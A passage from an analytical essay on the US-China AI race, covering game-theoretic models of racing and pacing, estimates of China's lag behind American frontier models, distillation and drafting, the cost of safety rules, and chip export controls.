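Secrecy weakens this threat. For example, each firm might learn about its rival's new models only when they are released, six months after they are developed. If safety progresses at half the firms' top speed, the rival could race in secret for those six months and gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed development. In the intermediate region, provided the hazard never rises too high, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. With a low hazard, pacing fails however short the delay is, and with a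 high enough hazard it can survive any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could help by making unreleased models visible.

This appears to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous. But the teams in their model choose once and cannot respond to cheating, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to reality because development takes years. Armstrong and colleagues' result is still a reason not to tell everyone that a race is close when there is no agreement to enforce.

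Fudenberg and Koh write about companies and say only that their results might apply to the United States and China. A government would lose more than profits in a disaster, which should make pacing more attractive to it. But it would be harder to monitor than a company that had invited evaluators in.

### Three laboratories sharing one risk

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster competing American laboratories would develop AI than they would under a common rule. The paper models a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate AI engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its compute to devote to making models more capable.

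Gan identifies two reasons for a laboratory to go too fast. The first is that arriving earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. The second, which Gan calls the hazard externality, is that a catastrophe would destroy every laboratory's business, but each of three laboratories counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds to the industry.

| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
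|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The same, with no contest for a prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule would maximise the laboratories' own combined payoff, so even without counting anyone else's losses, they would collectively prefer to go almost four times more slowly. But no laboratory would keep to that pace voluntarily. Gan calculates that if one did, its rivals would cut their research only from 50 to 35 per cent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is 27 per cent of what a binding rule for everyone would achieve, which weakens the case for a race to the top more than the case for a law.

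Safety work alone does not stop the race either. If every laboratory had to spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety instead of 5 per cent, each would still spend all the rest on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 per cent. The White House Accord asks for audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it to reduce risk somewhat without slowing anyone down.

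The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then adjusted the strength of the contest until racing laboratories chose to spend half of their compute on research. The model can therefore show what would follow from such a race, but it is not evidence that laboratories are in one. When Gan tries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent. That is still a large improvement, but the contest explains less of the gap.

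Gan's model leaves China out. The full common rule would delay the end of takeoff by 51 months, while Amodei thinks American models usually lead Chinese ones by six to 12 months. A supporter of the race argument could accept everything in the model and still reject that rule unless China adopted it too. The version capped at 12 months is a fairer test of what the United States might do alone. It would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 per cent, but it could still use up the whole American lead.

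### What goes into the models

Each of these models either assumes a probability of catastrophe or derives it from other assumptions. Roussel and colleagues use a 15 per cent chance that a race ends in catastrophe, while in Gan's main case the chance is 75 per cent. Roussel and colleagues chose their figure themselves, partly on the basis of surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on that scale. The New Indian Express wrongly calls it a survey median. In the illustrative example, dividing both probabilities by ten would keep racing dominant until D reached 990, eleven times as high as before. Even if both apply the game theory correctly, somebody who thinks an accident very unlikely will therefore see a prisoner's dilemma where somebody more worried sees a stag hunt.

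The models also do not show how large the prize or the catastrophe would be. The New Indian Express notes that a large enough catastrophe can justify any pause, and that the people who want the pause are the ones asserting its size. The same is true of the prize and the people who want to race.

Each side's beliefs about the other matter as much as the facts. Suppose D is really 120 for both countries, but each thinks the other puts it at 20 and will race no matter what. Both will race and get −18, although both could have had 0. Neither will discover its mistake, because the other will race, as it expected. If China really did put D at 20, though, it would race whatever the United States did, and at D = 120 the United States would do better to race as well.

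Finally, governments are not single players with one set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president faces elections every four years, and that what helps the ruling party may harm the country. Voters could see a lost lead before the next election, but they would never see a catastrophe that a pause had prevented.

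## How far behind China is

A longer lead over China gives the United States more time for caution. Published estimates of that lead in 2026 range from about six weeks to more than a year. They vary this much mainly because they measure different things. Some compare each country's best models, while others assess a single Chinese model. Some cover general ability, and others only hacking. Some count the months since American models were at China's current level, while others forecast how many months China will need to reach the current American level.

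### Counting backward and forward

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) separates two meanings of "months behind". The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current capability. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current capability. Most published figures are backward-looking, because a forward-looking figure requires a forecast rather than just past data.

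Suppose the leader is 7 points ahead on some scale and has been gaining 14 points a year. It had the follower's present score six months ago, so the backward-looking gap is six months. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present score. That is also six months if the follower gains 14 points a year, but more than eight months if it gains 10. Now suppose the leader suddenly jumps another 7 points. A follower gaining 14 points a year will need twelve months to reach the leader's new score, but the backward-looking gap is still six months because the date when the leader passed the follower's score hasn't changed.

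Margin, the premise that a pause would use up the lead, depends on the forward-looking gap, which is the number of months Chinese companies would need at their current pace to match today's American models. A backward-looking figure will understate how long a pause could last before China caught up if the leader has just made a large jump.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The most useful measure is probably the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for a model's general capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculates it from many benchmarks. No single benchmark can compare all models, because strong models solve nearly everything on an easy test and weak models solve almost nothing on a hard one.

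Epoch borrows a method called item response theory from the design of school exams. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50 per cent, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. Each model has one capability number. The predicted score is then:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A five-point difference in capability between two models produces a much smaller gap in scores near the top of a benchmark's range than in the middle. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, models with capabilities of 150 and 155 score 50 and 73 per cent, while models at 170 and 175 score 98 and 99 per cent.

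Epoch fits all these numbers together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. A model does not have to take every test, and nobody has to decide how much each test counts, though someone still has to choose which tests to include. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to a little less than a month of progress.

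By this measure, Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. The average covers the period up to about the end of 2025.

Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models with closed ones, a slightly different question, although many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. It estimates that open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026, or eight points. That is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A developer can therefore match the closed models of four months ago and still have much more than four months of work to do to catch up.

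### The case of Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, of which 24 tested vision or the ability to act as an agent and none tested cyber skills, biology or very long documents. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. OpenAI had launched Sol only a week before K3 was announced, and Anthropic had launched Fable 5 five weeks before, so China seemed to have almost caught up in the areas these benchmarks covered.

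Within days, scaling01 had produced several estimates of the gap.

| Method | Months behind |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American releases | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, fitted trends | 2.9 |
| Preliminary ECI, nearest American releases | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Preliminary ECI, fitted trends | 6.1 |
| ECI, forward to Claude Mythos Preview | 11 (range 8.7 to 14.4) |

The company Artificial Analysis makes its index by averaging benchmarks with weights it chooses. On that index, K3 scored between Opus 4.8, which was seven weeks old, and Fable 5. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the weight, and K3 is very good at those. In scaling01's view, the index measures everyday usefulness better than general capability.

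The ECI also draws on tests where K3 did worse. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. K3's overall ECI score was between those of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released in February and March.

The fitted trends give larger gaps because they compare each country's general progress, so one unusually good release counts for less. They estimate the gap better if K3 was a lucky outlier, but overstate it if K3 marked the start of faster Chinese progress.

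The forward-looking figure of 11 months is the projected time for Chinese models to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched to a limited group on 7 April. Epoch had not scored Mythos Preview, so scaling01 estimated a score of 161 from Anthropic's own version of the index. The Chinese trend would reach 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after the launch, and Moonshot's trend would reach it after about eight and a half months. Mythos Preview does not affect the backward-looking gap, because K3 was far weaker.

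Even eleven months overstates how long the American lead would last in a pause, because more than three of those months had already passed when Moonshot announced K3. If the United States had frozen its best model at Mythos Preview's level that day, Chinese models, on their existing trend, would have caught up in less than eight months.

K3's preliminary ECI score was 155.53. Epoch later gave it 157.33, which still puts it between GPT-5.3 Codex (156.22) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.55) on the same list, and still 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. A straight line between the two American models gives a lag of 4.9 months, compared with scaling01's central estimate of 5.3.

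The uncertainty in K3's score matters more than this revision. Epoch's 90 per cent range for the score runs from 154.74 to 159.70. With the American scores held fixed, K3 would be seven or eight months behind at the bottom of that range and three or four at the top. The tests are not precise enough to measure the gap to a fraction of a month.

### What government testers found

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own results had suggested about two months. CAISI used a simpler version of the same exam method, which gives each task a difficulty but no slope. It weighted five domains equally: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

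DeepSeek V4 Pro looked as good as the company claimed on well-known public tests. It scored 90 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, one point below Claude Opus 4.6, and beat Opus by 97 to 92 on one mathematics competition. It did much worse on tests that developers had little or no chance to see. It scored 44 per cent to Opus's 60 on CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, and 46 to Opus's 63 on a set of abstract puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps mostly private.

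CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls on chips, so the government has some interest in finding China well behind. But CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and Epoch's scores are consistent with its findings. Epoch gives DeepSeek V4 Pro 149.24, just under GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored higher on Epoch's list. Its score of 151.00 put it five or six months behind. DeepSeek is the most famous Chinese developer, but a test of its latest model can overstate how far behind China is.

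Government testers at Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI focused on K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not give the gap in months. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models turned an average of 20 flaws into attacks that could take over the target, while K3 did not turn any into such an attack.

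Other estimates do measure the cyber gap in months. In July the British institute put two leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of the ECI for cyber skills alone and found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. The American lead in cyber therefore seems at least as long as the lead in general capability. That is some comfort to people who worry about falling behind for a year, since a short lead would matter most in cyberattacks. But a model that is months behind can still be dangerous. K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

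### Where the estimates could be wrong

All these estimates compare released models, but the best model may be one that a company has not yet released. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its launch. Chinese companies also delay releases, so only the difference in delay affects the gap. American companies generally test for longer, which scaling01 thinks could add another month to their true lead. They may also have had stronger models ready in July that they were unwilling to release. This extra lead matters most to someone who expects recursive self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

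Developers can also train towards the benchmarks. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, companies across much of the industry routinely buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. If everyone did this equally, it would inflate all the scores without changing the gap much. But DeepSeek's poor results on unpublished tests suggest that public benchmarks overstate its abilities more than those of its American competitors. According to the same piece, GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than the best American models.

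Chinese models are often cheap to use. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared them. Across the seven, it ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. *Red Lines*, a 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), found Chinese prices up to 17 times lower on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. But low prices don't necessarily mean that the models are cheap to run, because prices can fall below costs during a price war, and there is a fierce one in China.

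The United States has an advantage in how fast its models work and how many copies it can run. American models generally need less text to reason their way to an answer, according to scaling01, and American companies have more and newer chips. If two countries had equally good models, the ECI would show no gap between them, even if one had five times the computing power. That country could run about five times as many copies of its model, and so test more research ideas or attack more networks at once.

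### Whether the gap is closing

The strongest recent claim that China is closing the gap comes from the American firm Bloomberg Intelligence. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports its estimate of 5 October that the best Chinese models were 3 per cent behind, down from 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. The estimate uses a benchmark called LiveBench, on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave the same figure four days later and called it the lowest on record.

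How much time a 3 per cent gap in scores represents depends on how fast scores were rising. LiveBench's 2.3-point gap would mean a little over two months if American scores had been rising by a point a month, but it could mean much longer if they had almost stopped rising because the test had become too easy. Stanford University's AI Index 2026 reports a gap of 2.7 per cent, which is equally hard to convert into time. Besides, only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.

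By late November, however, several American companies were well ahead of every Chinese one on another index. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that hurt Chinese models, so these scores aren't directly comparable with K3's in July.

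Tom's Hardware suggested that the gap could grow to nine months because the United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries, and American developers had improved their defences against distillation. Z.ai had reportedly delayed new models for lack of chips. But the nine-month figure is partly a forecast of what these restrictions will do, and the article weakens its case by treating Epoch's cyber result as a measure of the gap in general intelligence.

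Its starting point was an estimate of three to six months from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Tom's Hardware had reported the study in September in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, so it has a reason to emphasise how good open-weight models are. CNAS, which wants Washington to respond more strongly to Chinese AI, gives a range of three to 12 months and says China is catching up fast.

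Others see a steady gap. CAISI's trend lines put the American frontier about eight months ahead, and scaling01's lines for the ECI never cross. But scaling01's lines for the Artificial Analysis index show China overtaking the United States in late 2027. That projection extends the trend a long way, and the November scores already look inconsistent with it.

This table uses Epoch's scores as a further check. Each model listed had the highest ECI of any Chinese model when it came out, and all the scores come from the same edition of the index. The last column shows how much earlier the American frontier models scoring just above and just below each Chinese model came out.

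| Chinese model | Released | ECI | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | 7.5 to 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.7 to 7.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 31 March 2026 | 149.4 | 7.8 to 9.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 150.9 | 4.6 to 6.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | 5.0 to 6.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 153.6 | 5.2 to 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |

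China seems to have gained about three months between December and July, although not steadily. Part of this could be noise, since each score is uncertain by a couple of points either way. The table also measures the backward-looking gap on the days when Chinese models set records, which is when it was smallest. After each record, the gap grows by a month every month until the next one. Still, seven Chinese records in a row are better evidence than K3 alone.

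The gap probably narrowed in the first half of 2026, then stopped narrowing or widened in the autumn. For general capability, a backward-looking gap of about five to eight months fits the best evidence. That is close to Amodei's six to 12 months and well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for by 2028.

### Strengths that model scores leave out

A country needs more than good models to get power from AI. China leads in electricity, manufacturing, industrial robots and the spread of open-weight models. The United States leads in computing power and advanced chips, and its companies attract researchers more easily. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian examines several Chinese advantages that people in Washington cite against slowing down, and argues that most of them would do little to help China overtake the United States during a slowdown.

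Chips are China's main weakness. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT will do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, according to Tom's Hardware, while Nvidia's Rubin will do 50 quadrillion. Rubin also has twice the memory and can read from it about five times as fast. China could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but it would have to make them without the most advanced chipmaking machines, which it cannot buy. The United States is vulnerable too, because Nvidia relies on factories in Taiwan to make its chips, and a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply that keeps the United States ahead.

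China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that China has less per person than the United States. Cheap power helps China run inefficient chips, but it cannot make up for a shortage of chips. The advantage would matter much more if China had enough chips, because new data centres in the United States often wait years for a grid connection.

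China also trains many engineers, and some prominent researchers have returned from the United States to lead Chinese laboratories. But of 100 Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, according to Qian, and have less computing power for experiments. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, which makes its results more impressive and suggests that a shortage of people is not what holds Chinese AI back.

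Qian also doubts that data gives China an advantage. Chinese surveillance produces a lot of it, but developers in both countries start from much the same public internet, only about 1.1 per cent of which is in Chinese. Recent gains have come increasingly from the later stages of training, which need specialised data that Chinese companies often still buy.

Adoption is harder to compare. By mid-2025 the Chinese government counted more than 500 million users of generative AI, well over the American population. CNAS reports that low prices and permissive licences are also helping Chinese models enter manufacturing, energy and the car industry abroad. But the user count includes occasional users and does not show how much AI raises output, which matters more if Ding is right that countries gain power by spreading a technology through their economies.

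China is far ahead in robotics and manufacturing. Its factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while American factories installed about 34,000. China also produces more than a quarter of the world's manufactured goods. If a war depended on which side could build more drones, a six-month American lead in language models might not make up for China's manufacturing advantage.

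Supporters of racing can argue that the United States needs its lead in software even more because it is weaker in manufacturing. But China would have its factories and power stations whether or not the United States slowed its training of new models. People who worry about them should want the United States to build more of its own, which a pause in training would not prevent.

The comparison also makes it hard to say when the American lead would be long enough. Several people told Qian during a visit to Washington that the United States should extend its lead first and would then feel more comfortable about slowing down, but none could say how long the lead would have to be. Until someone specifies a length, even a two-year lead could seem too short, because China will still be ahead in something.

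## What a slowdown would do to the American lead

The effect of a slowdown on the American lead depends partly on how fast China moves in the meantime. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. This limit assumes that Chinese projects would be "unpaced", as he puts it in a passage that Qian quotes. Other writers think Chinese companies would slow down too, even if they didn't want to, because much of their progress comes from following American companies. If these writers are right, the United States could slow down for longer than Amodei's limit suggests.

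### The arithmetic of slowing down

Let f be the American speed during a slowdown, as a fraction of its normal speed. Let g be the Chinese speed, as a fraction of the speed that had kept the gap constant. If the slowdown lasts T months, the lead shrinks by (g − f) × T months.

Suppose the lead is seven months, the average Epoch AI found, and the United States spends a year at half speed. If China keeps its speed, the lead shrinks by (1 − 0.5) × 12, or six months, which leaves one month. If China slows to three quarters of its speed, the lead shrinks by three months, which leaves four months.

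| American speed | Chinese speed | American lead after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Half | Full | 1 month |
| Half | Three quarters | 4 months |
| Halt | Full | −5 months (China leads) |
| Halt | Three quarters | −2 months (China leads) |
| Halt | Half | 1 month |

If the United States halted completely, China would catch up in seven months at full speed, or in a little over nine months at three-quarters speed. To stay ahead through a year-long halt, the United States would need China to slow to below about 58 per cent of its normal speed. A December 2026 ChinaTalk analysis adds two months to the lead for models that American companies have not yet released, which would add two months to every row of the table.

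The value of g could fall below 1 because the Chinese government chose to slow down or Chinese companies ran short of chips. It could also fall because American companies had slowed down, leaving their followers less to copy.

### Drafting

ChinaTalk compares following the leader in AI to "drafting" in cycling, where a rider keeps up with less effort because the rider in front blocks the wind. A follower can distill the leader's models and learn which research ideas work without paying to test the ones that failed. If it waits a few months, it can buy training data, or the practice tasks on which models learn by trial and error, at a much lower price. It can also read the leader's published research, and obtain unpublished research by hiring people who know it or by stealing it.

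ChinaTalk builds on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. The past relationship between compute and capability suggests that this should put them about 13 months ahead. The Institute then used the few available experiments on distillation to estimate that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 months of that lead by copying. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares this to giving China four times as many chips. The figures are consistent if each doubling of compute is worth about three and a quarter months, since a 16-fold advantage is four doublings and a fourfold increase is two.

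If compute puts China 13 months behind and distillation recovers 6.5 of them, those two estimates explain the entire observed gap, leaving no room for other kinds of drafting or better Chinese research to have narrowed it. ChinaTalk itself suspects that drafting as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months. Either compute sets China back more than the Institute thinks, or distillation recovers less.

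Even so, the estimate gives a rough idea of g. Suppose China would be 14 months behind on compute alone, and drafting always recovers half of that gap, leaving an actual lead of seven months. If the United States then runs at half speed for a year while China's own work continues as before, the underlying gap falls from 14 months to eight, and the actual lead falls from seven to four. This matches the second row of the table, where China moves at three quarters of its usual speed. A full halt for a year would reduce the underlying gap to two months and the actual lead to one, as in the last row. In general, if drafting recovers a share r of the gap, g = 1 − r(1 − f).

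Drafting probably would not fade this smoothly. Chinese companies take months to absorb an American model, so at the start of a slowdown they would still be learning from models that were already out. In the extreme case, they would continue at full speed until they caught up after seven months. With nothing left to copy, they would then need about seven more months of their own work to pull ahead. A short slowdown could therefore set the United States back nearly as much as Amodei assumes, even if a long one set it back much less than he assumes.

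Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares China to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The comparison exaggerates China's dependence, because Chinese companies can also make progress on their own. But if they did overtake American companies, the Americans could start copying them, which would be easy as long as the best Chinese models stayed open-weight.

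### How much distillation explains

American companies now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. A company that is behind can avoid some of this computation by training its model on the answers of one already trained this way. Hindustan Times cites an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

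In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September it reported more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies over five months, most of them from Alibaba. These are Anthropic's own counts of what it judged to be distillation, and it competes with the companies it accuses. It also wants Congress to outlaw distillation on this scale, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*.

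The number of messages does not show how much the Chinese companies gained from them. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, examined the February figures in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were far too few to matter for its next model. Moonshot and MiniMax may have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), enough to noticeably improve the later stages of training. But Lambert doubted that distillation was crucial, or that its effect could easily be expressed in months. Training on a stronger model's outputs sometimes makes a model worse. And in reinforcement learning a model has to train on its own attempts, so copied outputs cannot replace that stage.

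Lambert wrote before Anthropic's September report, which described more than ten times as many exchanges. The higher count weakens his point about quantity, but the one about reinforcement learning still holds.

Helen Toner, who leads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, similarly said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) that distillation clearly helps Chinese companies but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. It can speed up or replace parts of training but cannot reproduce a whole model. War on the Rocks (2026) attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and predicts that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress without ending it.

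These objections weaken the case for drafting less than the case for distillation. If American companies made fewer advances, some of the other things Toner lists, such as research ideas that leak or leave with employees, would also diminish. Her remark that Chinese scientists are innovative matters more here, because they would keep innovating during an American slowdown.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how a company with a tenth of its rival's compute could compete. It might innovate faster, but the richer company can run more experiments and pay for the best researchers. It might reproduce the leader's ideas, as academics did in nearly matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months. But that takes time, and the leader can copy in return. Training on the leader's outputs looks most useful. Epoch guesses that this cuts the compute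 needed severalfold, though not tenfold, and that the savings can be much larger for a narrow skill.

That is close to the Institute for Progress's factor of four, but both estimates draw on experiments with DeepSeek's R1, so they are not fully independent.

Better evidence comes from companies that have had to do without distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences in the autumn of 2026, and Anthropic says this cut the data that distillers collected by 90 to 99 per cent. In November a person familiar with Z.ai's plans said that the safeguards were part of the reason its next flagship model was late, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Another source said that Moonshot had also slowed down and begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. Moonshot denies that distillation produced K3's gains.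 ByteDance told its staff in July that it would not distil other companies' models, and its founder admitted that it was falling behind as a result. All this comes from unnamed sources or a paraphrase in the Chinese press, but it suggests that losing access to American models slows Chinese companies down.

ChinaTalk doubts that the defences will hold completely. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Companies can hide a model's reasoning, but customers can still see each step the model takes when it writes software on their machines.

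If the defences held, an American slowdown would no longer slow China through distillation, but the United States would probably still be better off. In the earlier example, stopping all drafting would eventually raise the lead from seven months to 14, and a year at half speed would then leave a lead of eight months instead of four. The lead would take time to grow because Chinese companies would keep what they had already learned. Some might also become more independent. ByteDance's founder thinks distillation makes it possible to close the gap but very hard to take the lead.

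### Limiting inputs and delaying releases

The likely loss also depends on the form of the slowdown. ChinaTalk considers both limits on what companies can use to develop AI and a longer wait before they release it.

A limit on inputs might cap a company's compute or restrict its use of AI for AI research. If each doubling of compute is worth three and a quarter months, halving it would set the American companies back by about that much once, and they would then progress roughly as before. Drafting halves the underlying gap, so the actual lead would shrink by less than two months. Giving up three quarters of their compute would double the loss. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would use up a good part of the lead but probably not all of it.

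This calculation assumes that American compute keeps growing from its lower level. If Congress froze total American compute, every doubling of Chinese compute would shorten the underlying gap by another three and a quarter months. Unless the cap rose as China's capacity grew, the United States would eventually lose its lead.

Delaying releases would hurt the American lead less than slowing development would. If American companies built new models at the usual rate but held them for an extra six months of testing, Chinese companies would get access to each model six months later. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay about the same or even widen, since Chinese companies would have less American work to learn from. But the lead would look smaller to customers, who would be comparing an older American model with a new Chinese one. Officials who judged the lead by public benchmarks might abandon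 the policy even though it was working.

Holding a model back also gives thieves more time to steal it. Toner reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023. In January 2026, a court convicted a man who had stolen confidential information while working at Google, much of it about AI chips. A thief who copied the numbers that make up a finished model would have all its abilities without needing distillation.

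Delaying a model's release gives little extra time to address the most serious risks. Testers have longer to find out how customers might misuse the model, but the developer can meanwhile use it to build the next one. Someone who fears losing control of AI would have more reason to want limits on the inputs to AI development, even though these reduce the American lead more than a delayed release does.

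### What safety rules would cost

Most of the AI safety laws that Congress and the states have considered are much milder than either of these. Scott Alexander estimated their cost in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025). The main bills required large companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties and report the results to the government. Alexander put the testing at $25 million a year, which is a tenth of a per cent of the $25 billion minimum he gave for training a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the total to about 1 per cent. He allowed another 1 per cent for a second round of rules, including outside audits.

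If the United States could train a model ten times as large as China's best, a 2 per cent increase in cost would reduce that to about 9.8 times. Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage in compute amounts to a lead of one to two years. On that scale, the rules would shorten the American lead by three to six days.

He may have underestimated the cost, and he considers a case in which ten rules each add 10 per cent. Together they would double the cost of training, halve the size of model a company could afford and use up four to seven months of the American lead. But nobody has shown that disclosure laws cost anything like this much, and anyone who cites China as a reason to reject one should explain why a delay of a few days matters.

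Supporters of a pause cannot use Alexander's estimate, which covers paperwork and tests that barely delay a training run. A year-long halt could shorten the American lead by up to a year. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days between generations falls in between. "Regulation" could shorten the lead by three days or by a year, so the objection that China would catch up means little until someone specifies the rule.

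Some rules might even lengthen the lead. California's law makes large developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft. Chips that report their location would help inspectors verify a future pause and would also make smuggling harder.

### Export controls

If the United States wants to slow down without losing its lead, it can try to slow China as well. Export controls do this at several points in the supply chain. Since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have kept the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, out of China. Since 2022 exporters have needed a licence to ship Nvidia's H100, then its leading AI chip, to China. Since late 2024 American rules have also covered the fast memory such chips need.

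The controls left a large gap, because Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in other countries. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented servers there. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for foreign data centres that give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s. It also restricts shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

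There is good evidence that controls work when governments enforce them. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit that favours slowing AI down, reports that Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent after Malaysia began requiring export permits. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. If each release is an equal step forward, Moonshot's g would fall to 0.5. But Moonshot depends unusually heavily on foreign data centres, so this is probably close to the worst case for a Chinese company.

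Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects curbs on distillation to work faster than limits on foreign compute. He expects the curbs on distillation to interfere with updates to existing models, and the limits on compute mainly to delay the next generation. A single good Chinese model is therefore weak evidence that controls have failed. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* uses a factory comparison to make a similar point. A country with few production lines can still build one flagship product, but it cannot build many or serve a large market cheaply.

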